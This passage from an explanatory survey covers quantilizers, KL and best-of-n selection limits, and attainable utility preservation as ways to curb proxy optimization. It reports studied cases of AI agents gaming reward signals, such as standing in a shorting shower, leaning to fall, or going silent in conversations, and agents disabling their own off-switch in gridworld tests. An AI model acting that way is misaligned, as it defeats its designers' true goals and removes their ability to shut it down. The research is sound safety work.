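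The designers also need a value for *k*. Gillen suggests measuring the proxy's error on examples of ordinary behaviour that the agent did not train on, or using theoretical limits on that error. The theoretical limits can be loose. In one example Gillen cites, the limit for a program that recognizes handwritten digits was about 16%, while its actual error rate was about 1.8%. Overestimating *k* by that much would triple the assistant's q, making the assistant safer than necessary and less useful.

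Gillen argues that assuming worst-case costs is appropriate even though nobody thinks a real adversary assigns them, because stronger optimization selects for actions whose value the proxy overestimates, which brings the outcome closer to the worst case. According to *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the AI Safety Camp research programme, an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective should maximize expected utility. Quantilizing makes sense when the designers can't rely on those beliefs, and the group found situations in which a maximizer's behaviour is very sensitive to its starting assumptions.

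The pessimism also makes the agent avoid narrowing the future down to a few outcomes, even excellent ones. Arbital notes that the imagined adversary can make any outcome very bad if it was very improbable to begin with. If a good long-term future is very unlikely on present trends, a quantilizer would therefore tend to fall short of it.

### Whether to leave out the very top

A quantilizer can still pick the highest-ranked action, which seems the most likely to be an exploit. Altair (2023), in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asks why a quantilizer doesn't sample between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

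Both changes weaken the guarantee against the adversary described above. The band from the 90th to the 99th percentile contains 9% of the base distribution, so sampling from it multiplies probabilities by 11.1 instead of 10, and it gives up the best scores. In the dinner example, the guarantee would fall from 0.75 to about 0.72. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is far riskier. If one ordinary booking in a thousand goes to the restaurant at that point in the ranking, the adversary can give it a hidden cost of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Choosing at random protects the agent because the adversary can't concentrate the cost on an action the agent is sure to take.

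These calculations assume that errors could be anywhere in the ranking. If the designers have reason to think the errors are mostly at the top, leaving out the top can be better. In the example with three answers, an agent that excluded the top 2% and sampled from the next 49% would always give answer A, which has a true value of 0.9, while no ordinary quantilizer does better than 0.88.

If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, a smaller q does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also describes a milder case, in which extreme errors are only somewhat more common and further selection becomes useless.

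Gillen assumes the agent has more information than an average error. It has a range of estimates for each policy's true value and a limit on how far those estimates can mislead on ordinary policies. In Gillen's simulations, the best policy is often an ordinary quantilizer, but it leaves out the top of the ranking when the estimates there are too uncertain. A reply to Altair says that if the designers knew exactly how the true values and the errors were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile. However, small mistakes about those distributions can change the answer substantially.

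Another reply points out that cutting off the top suits modest tasks, such as stacking blocks. A task beyond what people can ordinarily do, such as curing cancer, requires an improbable action, which no band within the human range will provide. One commenter on *Explained Simply* doubts that a lower band would help much in practice, since it would probably contain bad actions too.

### When the proxy can be wrong in both directions

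Taylor's guarantee accounts only for harms. Carey examined what happens when the proxy may also miss benefits, writing the true objective as V = U + I, where U is the proxy and I is everything it leaves out. Demonstrations of the task serve as the agent's base distribution, and Carey assumes that I averages at least −*k* across them. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still do it when demonstrating the task. The possible values of I then determine which agent has the best guarantee.

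If hidden harms can be arbitrarily large but hidden benefits can't exceed some limit *c*, a quantilizer is best. Its guarantee becomes

expected V ≥ expected U − *k*/q − *c*(1 − q)/q.

When *c* = 0, this is the earlier guarantee. The last term appears because the demonstrations can now include harms that are cancelled out by benefits elsewhere. At q = 0.01, that term equals 99*c*, so even small hidden benefits can make the guarantee useless. In the dinner example, with q = 0.2, hidden benefits of up to 0.05 would reduce the guaranteed value from 0.80 to 0.60.

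If hidden harms are limited to *c* but hidden benefits are not, either the maximizer or the imitator has the best guarantee. The maximizer has the highest possible U and can lose at most *c*. The imitator loses at most *k* on average, but from the ordinary level of U. A quantilizer with q below 1 would have a lower U than the maximizer and could lose just as much, since all the actions it takes may be harmful while those it excludes are beneficial.

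If harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the demonstrators offers any guarantee. Any other agent takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. The first could have a terrible hidden effect and the second a wonderful one, with the two cancelling out in the demonstrators' average. Even a small departure from the demonstrations can then make the expected loss arbitrarily large, if the hidden effects are large enough.

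It isn't obvious which of these cases describes the real world. Taylor had already identified a relevant difficulty, which researchers discuss in terms of butterfly effects. Leaving home five minutes late changes whom a person meets and what those people do next, and over decades the consequences may be enormous. People reasonably ignore these consequences because they are as likely to be good as bad. But an action's harms and benefits cancel only on average. Suppose half of all ordinary actions will eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half 1,000 units of harm. The base distribution does no net harm on average, but its expected harm, not counting the benefits, is 500. With q = 0.5, the bound on expected harm is 1,000, and the agent would reach it if all the harmful actions ranked in the upper half.

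This removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that quantilizers would do this much harm. If U is unrelated to the distant effects, selecting for high U doesn't change the mix of good and bad effects, so they still cancel. They stop cancelling if harmful actions tend to score higher on U, which is more likely if the agent can foresee consequences that people can't. For example, a trading system might recognize that one of many ordinary-looking trades would set off a market crash it would profit from. If U measures profit, that trade will rank near the top. The objection is therefore more serious for very capable agents with broad effects than for an assistant that books dinners.

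### A maximizer limited to short descriptions

Another objection is that a quantilizer is really just a maximizer. Suppose an agent's plans are computer programs, and the base distribution generates them by tossing a coin for each bit. Any particular *n*-bit program then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. If q is set to the same value, the best *n*-bit program has enough probability to fill the top fraction q by itself, so every program the quantilizer might pick scores at least as high on the proxy. The quantilizer therefore does at least as well on the proxy as a maximizer limited to *n*-bit programs.

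The reverse is also roughly true. A maximizer can use a fixed pseudo-random procedure to list programs drawn from the same base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ will belong to the top fraction q, so one should appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. Specifying its position takes about *n* bits, plus a fixed number for the procedure itself, so a maximizer with slightly more than *n* bits can match the quantilizer.

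If q is one in a million, *n* is about 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary computer text. But a very short instruction can do a lot of damage, for instance by starting a dangerous program somebody else wrote. Critics conclude that quantilizing is no safer than limiting the length of an AI system's output, a precaution that safety researchers had already judged inadequate.

The equivalence is sound, but it is an objection to quantilizers only when the base distribution is as indiscriminate as coin tosses. If a humanoid robot has to make coffee and the base distribution consists of random signals to its motors, nearly every action leaves it twitching on the floor. Getting coffee would require a very small q, at which the guarantee is worthless. If the base distribution instead consists of people's attempts to operate the robot with a joystick, and about half of those succeed,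 a quantilizer that samples from the quarter of attempts it predicts will go best would nearly always succeed. It is equivalent to an imitator of people plus a maximizer that controls two bits, enough to choose among four attempts. That choice is harmless when all four attempts are things a person might do with a joystick.

The protection therefore comes from the base distribution, and q determines how much of it the agent gives up. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that decision rules tend to seek power if changing the objective can redirect their choices. Its examples include a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. Randomizing over the best options isn't enough to prevent power-seeking when the base distribution doesn't make dangerous options rare.

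### Where a safe base distribution could come from

Human behaviour is the usual candidate for the source of ordinary actions, but it can contain the failures designers want to avoid. If one ordinary dinner booking in a thousand goes to a restaurant that has bought its reviews, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose such a place at most 1% of the time. But if one booking in ten goes to such a restaurant, the quantilizer could choose one every time.

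A very accurate model of human behaviour creates a different problem, because it may predict with near certainty what a particular person will do and leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers could vary the circumstances slightly, for example by listing the options in another order or making the room a little colder, and collect the resulting choices. This would usually be harmless, though they should avoid varying anything that affects which option is best, such as the temperature when the decision is whether to wear a coat.

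Jermyn considers a language model trained on human writing. The designers could prompt it to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, sample many descriptions, and keep one of the best. With only one sample, the plan is roughly as safe and capable as a person's, but the model may write in the voice of somebody who merely thinks they are good. Stronger selection makes improbable authors more likely, such as a biologist more brilliant than any alive, whose invention also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. It could also select a plan written in the character of a deceptive AI. Taylor had suggested avoiding this trade-off between safety and capability through targeted impact, which requires the agent to have a low impact only within a specified domain. Jermyn could not see how this would help, since the resulting algorithm seemed to be the same.

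Jermyn also argues that the extra capability takes a lot of computing power. Picking the best of 100 samples provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection, and getting to 20 bits takes about a million samples. Developers might gain more by using the same computing power for a larger model. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the models they sample from. On this view, they are useful where ordinary behaviour is already safe and needs only a little selection to succeed.

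## Quantilization over many decisions and in trained systems

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. An agent that makes many decisions can apply this limit to each decision or to its plan as a whole, and the two options can give very different levels of protection.

### Separate decisions and whole plans

Taylor gives an example with two independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, so every number is equally likely, and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it names a number between 0.875 and 1 both times. Such pairs make up 1/8 × 1/8, or 1/64, of the base distribution. If those pairs cause all the harm, the agent's expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution.

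If the agent quantilizes the two games jointly, it ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and samples from the best eighth, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. No pair becomes more than 8 times as likely, so expected harm rises by at most a factor of 8. However, the agent's average total is 1.67 instead of 1.88.

If an agent quantilizes each of *n* decisions separately, the worst-case factor is (1/q)ⁿ. For q = 1/2, it passes a million after 20 decisions. To keep the overall factor at 100 over 1,000 decisions, the agent would need a q of about 0.995 each time, which is hardly different from imitation. A joint quantilizer can use its whole allowance on the few decisions that matter most, but it has to rank entire plans.

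Quantilizing each game separately is much safer if harms add up. Each game would then contribute at most 8 times its ordinary harm, so the total would also be at most 8 times as large. Taylor warns against assuming that harms add up, using the example of a system that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program.

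Suppose the system's trades match the code of a dangerous AI. Each trade is only twice as likely as under the base distribution, so if harms simply added up across trades, the system would do at most twice the ordinary harm. But the harm comes from the full sequence, whose probability has risen from 2^(−1,000,000) to 1. A system that quantilized each trade by its profit would almost certainly never produce that sequence, and Taylor suspects that quantilizing decisions separately is usually safe. The difficulty is finding an assumption about harms that allows separate quantilization but rules out cases like this one.

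### Quantilal control

In the two games, the agent's first choice has no effect on the second. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) considers agents whose actions affect the situations they face later. It models these situations as a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a limited number of states, a reward for each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reference policy replaces the base distribution.

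Kosoy assumes that each state may carry a hidden penalty, which is never negative, and that penalties add up over time with the same discounting as rewards. The designers know only that the penalty averages at most η under the reference policy. As in the single-decision case, the agent seeks the best guaranteed value against an adversary, who here puts the whole penalty on the state whose share of the agent's time has grown by the largest factor. The agent therefore maximizes

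average reward − η × max over *s* of Z(*s*)/Z₀(*s*),

where Z(*s*) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state *s*, and Z₀(*s*) is the share under the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy spends 2% of its time in some room and the agent spends 10% there, the agent loses at least 5η. It must never enter a state that the reference policy never visits, because the factor would be infinite.

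The agent can find the best policy by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Some constraints make these shares consistent with how the process moves between states. Others keep the agent out of states the reference policy never visits, and require the guaranteed value to hold wherever the adversary puts the penalty. The probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share divided by the state's total. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilal control is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimal control.

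Under the assumption about penalties, a penalty in the share-trading example can depend on the whole sequence of trades only if the state records all of them, which would require about 2^(1,000,000) states. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, which a real agent would usually have to learn.

### Early experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The paper's simplest quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

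Let *p* be the fraction of states with a corrupted reward. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. At worst, every corrupted state passes and has a true reward of 0. The chance of picking a corrupted state is then at most *p*/(1 − δ), so the average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − *p*/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √*p*, which guarantees a reward of (1 − √*p*)². If one state in a thousand is corrupted (*p* = 0.001), the guaranteed reward is about 0.94 out of a possible 1, whereas an ordinary reward maximizer might receive almost nothing.

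They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupted tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while one, two or four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard method for maximizing reward, and with a softmax version that chooses actions more randomly. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps:

| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
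|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did far better than the other agents when good tiles outnumbered the corrupted one, though their results varied widely from run to run. With one good tile, an agent that chose evenly between it and the corrupted tile would have averaged 0.45. All three quantilizers scored lower than this, and the one with the highest threshold did little better than softmax Q-learning.

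Choosing actions at random can also fail if many actions lead to a corrupted state and only one leads to a good state, because the agent will then mostly end up in the corrupted one. Sampling among high-reward policies can fail in the same way, because they may all lead to the same corrupted state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general agent that samples among policies that collect their rewards from different states, but they consider it impractical to build. Joint quantilization has the same weakness if the base distribution contains many versions of one bad plan.

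Carey also tested quantilizers in 2019, ranking complete human demonstrations by the proxy and training a neural network to imitate the best fraction q. There were three tasks:

- In *Mountain Car*, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finishing line. There were 901 demonstrations.
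- In *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In *Video Pinball*, the proxy was the game's score, and the true objective subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped the ball. There were 380 demonstrations.

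The quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true objective in all three tasks, but they usually did not beat plain imitation. In *Hopper*, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with a larger q improved on it only slightly. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. This was surprising for *Video Pinball*, the only task covered by a theoretical guarantee.

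However, the guarantee assumes that the agent samples exactly from the best fraction of the base distribution. Carey's agents had a limited set of demonstrations, and the networks imitated them imperfectly. Taking the top 1% leaves about 38 episodes of *Hopper* but only about four games of pinball, which is very little to learn from.

### Divergence penalties and best-of-n

Two common ways of steering language models also limit how far they depart from a base distribution, which in this case is a reference model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Its score is the proxy U. They then train the language model π to maximize

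average U − β × D(π‖π₀), where D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

Here π₀ is the reference model, *y* is an answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. D is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each answer's probability, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Wang and colleagues give this objective as the standard one in 2026. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The agent in the railway example worked the same way, with k = 1/β.

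The other method is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of *n* answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this method is simple and works with almost any model, but can make reward hacking worse if the reward model is flawed. The table compares both methods with a quantilizer. In the table, *u* is an answer's position in the ranking by U, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

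| Method | Factor applied to an answer's probability | What the method limits |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q above the cut-off, 0 below it | The largest factor, to 1/q |
| Best-of-n | *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) | The largest factor, to *n* |
| KL penalty | e^(U/β), then rescaled | The average logarithm of the factor |

A quantilizer's divergence from its base distribution is log(1/*q*). For best-of-*n*, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 nats for *n* = 100.

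Limiting the divergence alone protects much less against rare answers than quantilization does. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1 nat has a q of about 0.37, so it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most 2.7 in a million. Another policy with the same divergence could give that answer 9.5% of the time.

### When extreme errors are common

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail badly when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that the reference model gives an answer scoring above *t* is 1/*t*². Answers that score above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. If training raises that probability to one in ten thousand, these answers add at least 100 to the average score, but the KL divergence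 from the reference model is less than 0.002 nats. Getting the same increase from answers that score above 10,000 would require about 0.13 nats, so the policy needs less divergence to exploit more extreme errors.

In this way, a policy can achieve any average score with almost no divergence. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so its average true value, V, is about the same too. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although they prove only that V doesn't improve. They don't show that training would find such a policy, and they note that capping the scores would prevent the problem.

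If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average V grow without limit. Heavy-tailed errors also undermine quantilizers. If the errors are independent of V and have much heavier tails than V, raising the cut-off eventually brings the average V back to its original level.

Kwa and colleagues tested two small reward models from that period and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. So these models probably didn't have the problem, but the result is weak evidence about the reward signals developers have used since.

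### Staying close to an imitator

The reference model is often an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to this model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Because the model has seen only limited data, it may give a small probability to an action the people would never take. An agent that copies the model then has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

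Their main theorem concerns situations that the imitator has never seen. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives simple ones more weight. One such pattern is "act like a person until this new event happens, then maximize U." No data contradict this pattern, since the event has never happened, and a short program can describe it. An agent can therefore switch to near-maximal pursuit of U after the event with only a small divergence. A quantilizer has the same weakness when its base distribution gives more weight to short programs. More data help very little, because simple new events keep occurring.

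The theorem assumes an imitator that nobody could build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference model, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from the reference model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent was silent much of the time. A second language model judged the reference model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

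These budgets are loose for a quantilizer. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million, while q = 0.1 corresponds to only 2.3 nats. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a quantilizer with a moderate q would fail, but it does show why the limit should cover the whole conversation. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and staying silent after that added little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, it was silent at least as often, even though its average divergence per word was lower.

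Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time. With high probability, an agent diverges from the people no more than it diverges from this imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build the imitator.

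### Choosing how hard to select

Reward hacking doesn't require heavy-tailed errors. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as *n* increases in best-of-n sampling, the average V either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. Suppose V equals an answer's position in the proxy's ranking up to the 95th percentile and is 0 above that. The average V is then

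*n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95^(*n*+1).

This is 0.45 for *n* = 1, peaks at 0.62 for *n* = 4 and drops to 0.07 by *n* = 50. A quantilizer with q = 0.31 achieves a higher average V, 0.69, because it puts less weight on the very top of the ranking.

Since there is at most one peak, developers can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the best *n* from a sample of answers whose true values are known. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks among *n* candidates at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λU). In one test, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. When *n* was about 50 or more, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n. To measure V for the sample, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a more powerful and expensive judge, but that judge would also be a proxy.

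Without such measurements, developers may still know ε², the proxy's mean squared error on the reference model's answers. Best-of-*n* makes no answer more than *n* times as likely, so the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most *n*ε², and the average error is at most √*n* × ε. If ε is 0.05, this bound is 0.1 for *n* = 4 and 0.5 for *n* = 100. Huang, Block and colleagues prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that the loss can grow at about this rate.

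Their alternative separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It multiplies an answer's probability by (U − λ)/β if the answer's score U is above a cut-off λ, and by 0 otherwise. This resembles a quantilizer, except that an answer's weight rises steadily with its score above the cut-off. Drawing more samples only brings the method closer to this rule, so its guarantee doesn't get worse. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-*n* as *n* increased, but levelled off with the new method. However, the best β depends on the proxy's error, which developers may not know.

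The best method also depends on how people measure success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the win rate, or how often one answer beats another in a direct comparison. By this measure, earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal, while a simple variant of best-of-n eliminates reward hacking and remains optimal.

Developers can also improve the proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that repeated rounds of RLHF reduce overoptimisation as the reward models become more accurate, but that the gains start to level off after three rounds. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reviews research which found that combining several reward models also reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

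Soft selection has had modest success in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with a verifier scoring 75 candidates. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. The better settings raised this rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations for every kind of verifier error.

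## Conservative agency: penalizing changes in what the agent could achieve

A quantilizer is only as safe as the ordinary behaviour it samples from. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed an agent that needs no examples of safe behaviour. It pursues its task while keeping its ability to pursue other goals roughly unchanged.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" treats writing an objective as a process with several rounds. For example, the designers of a factory robot give it a reward function, watch what it does, and correct the reward when they notice a mistake. The correction solves the problem if the robot only went to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot broke an expensive machine, because even a robot with the right reward can no longer use the machine.

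Nobody can write down the true objective, but some accidents get in the way of almost any objective. The broken machine could have made many kinds of widgets, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. So a robot that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) later described the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its real goal only after it has started acting. Until then, the agent does best by staying ready for many plausible goals.

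### The penalty, term by term

The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). In each situation, the agent gives an action *a* the score

R(*a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅).

- R(*a*) is the task reward, which is the agent's proxy objective.
- Each *i* is an auxiliary goal, with its own reward function. The agent isn't supposed to pursue these goals. Qᵢ(*a*) is the total discounted reward it could expect from goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then did its best at goal *i* alone.
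- ∅ means doing nothing for one step, so |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(∅)| is how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve goal *i*, compared with idling.
- Dividing by Σ Qᵢ(∅) turns the total change into a fraction of what the agent could achieve after idling. Otherwise the penalty would double if the designers doubled all the auxiliary rewards.
- λ is the weight of the penalty. Designers should set it higher if they think the task reward is more likely to be wrong.

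Suppose a robot has to deliver a part. A shortcut through the paint store is worth 1.0 but knocks over the shelves, while a detour is worth 0.9. There are two auxiliary goals, stacking crates and sweeping the floor, and the robot could get 5 from either one after idling. After the shortcut it could get only 1 from each, a total change of 8 out of 10, or 0.8. The detour leaves it a little closer to the crates and a little further from the broom, so it could get 5.25 and 4.75. That is a total change of 0.5 out of 10, or 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the scores are:

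- shortcut: 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6
- detour: 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.875

The robot therefore takes the detour. It would take the shortcut if λ were below about 0.13 and stand still if λ were above 18. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In this example, the robot would take the detour long before λ was low enough for it to take the shortcut, but the gap between the two thresholds would be much narrower if every way of doing the task were disruptive.

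### Choosing what to compare with

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines some choices that affect the comparison with doing nothing. Its measure, relative reachability, uses possible states of the world instead of auxiliary goals. A state has a reachability of 1 if the agent is already in it, less if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with some baseline.

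Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty. A simpler rule based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would give both the maximum penalty. AUP roughly generalizes relative reachability, which corresponds to having one auxiliary goal for each state. AUP is also easier to compute, because relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states.

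Using the obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The customer eating the sushi would be irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

Designers could instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

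AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, a comparison called the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent receives a penalty once for saving the vase and none for leaving it alone afterwards. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. The remedy is to simulate two cases and compare the results: one in which the agent acts and then does nothing for several steps, and one in which it does nothing throughout.

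Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either. If a car is on a winding road, letting go of the wheel leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, with this baseline, an agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but designers would have to define such a baseline separately for each task.

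### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. The agent had up to 20 steps to earn a reward of 1, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it made a particular mistake. The 30 auxiliary goals assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to each state, so none of them described the mistakes. The table compares an ordinary reward maximizer, relative reachability, a version of AUP that looks one step ahead, and the full version, which simulates nine steps.

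| Mistake to avoid | Maximizer | Relative reachability | One-step AUP | Full AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

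In the off-switch test, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. One-step AUP fails because an agent that idles at the first step can still disable the switch at the second. If the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, with a discount factor of 0.996, then disabling the switch now makes 250 attainable, and idling for a step first makes 249 attainable. One-step AUP therefore measures a change of only 1, although the agent would lose all 250 if it were shut down. Full AUP simulates idling past the moment of shutdown, so it compares an agent that is on with one that is off. The penalty is then large enough that the agent lets itself be shut down without finishing its task, which is the best possible result in this test.

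The off-switch test also shows why AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to achieve almost everything, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage avoiding shutdown. When Turner and colleagues changed AUP to penalize only losses, it failed this test and passed the other four.

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, mainly because it penalized only losses and compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five with AUP's choices on those two points. It is more surprising that as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for AUP. If an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, protecting its ability to achieve the right goal would take an enormous number of random ones. But these grids had only dozens of states, and the agents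 that simulated nine steps had perfect models of them.

### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved the experiments to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score measured how much the final pattern of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent.

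Random goals would have been too hard to learn in such a large world, so Turner and colleagues generated a single auxiliary goal automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain. It then trained on its task with a penalty whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

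The table compares AUP with an agent that the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Create cells, with few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Create cells, with many green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |

Oddly, the penalty increased the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide learning, as a well-chosen extra reward can. The results depended on which worlds the game generated. In a separate set of runs on the second task, the same settings removed only about half of the side effects and earned 98% of the reward.

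With a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in the last two tasks, where little changes unless the agent acts. But it earned less reward, and in the first task it usually earned none.

These tests show that AUP can work in a complicated world, but not that it works for the reason its designers gave. If it works because preserving many abilities protects the right one, more auxiliary goals should help, yet agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. They also tested the agents in the same worlds where the agents had trained, and the method doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training.

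### Tests on language-model agents

Research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly dealt with evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to constrain such agents while they act. It replaces the attainable values with scores from several weaker models, called overseers. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious baseline action.

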